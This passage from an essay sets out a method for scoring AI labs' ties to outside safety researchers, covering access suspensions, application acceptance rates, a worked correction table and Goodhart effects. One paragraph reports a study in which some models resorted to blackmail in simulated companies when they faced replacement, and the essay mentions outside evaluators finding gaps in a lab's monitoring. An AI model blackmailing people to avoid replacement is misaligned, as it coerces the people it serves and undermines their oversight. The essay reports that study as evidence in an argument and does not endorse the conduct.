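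The evidence about OpenAI is mixed. The company admitted the mistake and corrected it within eleven days, but its email did not mention a policy change. A researcher without a large following might have waited much longer. The researcher in this case was studying a television rather than OpenAI's models, so the case shows how the company handles errors rather than critics. Still, someone testing a model's safeguards could trigger the same kind of block.

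For each such incident, the coder can record what the researcher did, what the lab did and why it said it did so, how long it took to restore access, and whether it changed its rules. The same file should also cover lawsuits, legal threats and lost access after a critical report, including cases involving nonprofits. A simple count of suspensions would be unfair to labs with more users. It would also favour labs that publish their models' weights, since they can't suspend people who run the models on their own computers.

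Applications to access programmes provide a more systematic test. Suppose 80 researchers with similar experience share their application results, and half have published criticism of the lab. If the lab accepts 14 of the 40 non-critics (35%) and 6 of the 40 critics (15%), that would be a reason to ask it for an explanation. With groups this small, though, a much narrower gap could easily be chance.

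### Correcting two equal scores

Suppose Lab A and Lab B each advertise 60 ties, made up of 20 grants, 10 outside tests and 30 fellows. A coder removes grants still unpaid 18 months after the lab announced them, tests whose publication the lab controls, and fellows the lab hired within two years.

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised ties | 60 | 60 |
| Unpaid grants | −2 | −12 |
| Tests with lab-controlled publication | −2 | −8 |
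| Fellows later hired | −6 | −15 |
| Corrected ties | 50 | 25 |
| Corrected ties without any fellows | 26 | 10 |

Lab A has twice as many ties left, although the labs looked identical at first. The last row uses a stricter rule, under which a fellow whom the lab pays and supervises isn't independent of it, whether or not the lab hires her. This widens the gap to 2.6 to 1.

Some of the removals are uncertain. If Lab B pays all 12 outstanding grants next month, its corrected count rises from 25 to 37, so the coder should publish both figures. For this purpose, a lab controls publication if it can block a finding for being unfavourable, but not if it can remove only trade secrets.

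Removing hired fellows is the most debatable correction, because a lab that hires good safety researchers may be doing exactly what a careful lab should. The list is meant to count outsiders, so it excludes these hires, but they can appear in a separate measure of the lab's own safety staff. A lab could also get around the rule by delaying offers until the two years are over or by employing former fellows through a contractor. Publishing the number hired after one, two and three years would reveal a sudden change in timing.

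The corrected totals still combine grants, tests and fellows, which differ greatly in value. They show how much of a headline count remains after checking, but they are not useful for ranking labs. The number of tests remaining for Lab A, 8 against 2, is better evidence of a difference in culture than its total.

### Whether ties made for show still do good

One could reply that none of this matters much if the research is good. A grant made for publicity still pays a researcher's salary. Over 65% of Anthropic's fellows have published work from their fellowship. In one project, fellows tested 16 models from several labs in simulated companies, and some models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. Few companies would commission that result for publicity. FrontierMath also became a standard test for models from many companies, although a lab with an interest in the scores had paid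 for it.

This is a good argument for accepting the ties, but not for counting them as evidence of safety culture. It also assumes that ties made for show do no harm. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure further becomes useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it becomes harmful to that goal. Adding the lab's logo to another workshop is an example of the weak form. The strong form would occur if the lab closed its programme for critical evaluators to pay for more workshops, or if friendly researchers gained so much money and access that critics couldn't compete for jobs.

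"On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment" proves that the effect of optimising a measure depends on how often the measure differs from the goal by an extreme amount. If most labs inflate their counts by a few ties, the top of a ranking will still contain mostly labs with good safety cultures. If one lab can add hundreds of empty ties, it can take first place whatever its culture. An analyst can limit the damage by capping how much any single programme or announcement adds to a score.

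A tie made for show may still constrain the lab later. Once a lab has publicly promised to host evaluators, its staff can cite the promise, journalists can ask about it, and refusing the next request becomes embarrassing. But public promises have constrained labs only loosely so far, since four labs have weakened or dropped their pledges to stop development if their models became too dangerous.

A lab's response to a critical report is the best evidence on this point. After METR and Redwood found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, OpenAI provisionally agreed to another assessment of it. If that assessment goes ahead with at least as much access and freedom to publish, the first tie will have led to something more demanding, whatever OpenAI's original motive was. A coder should therefore record whether each critical evaluator came back, and on what terms.
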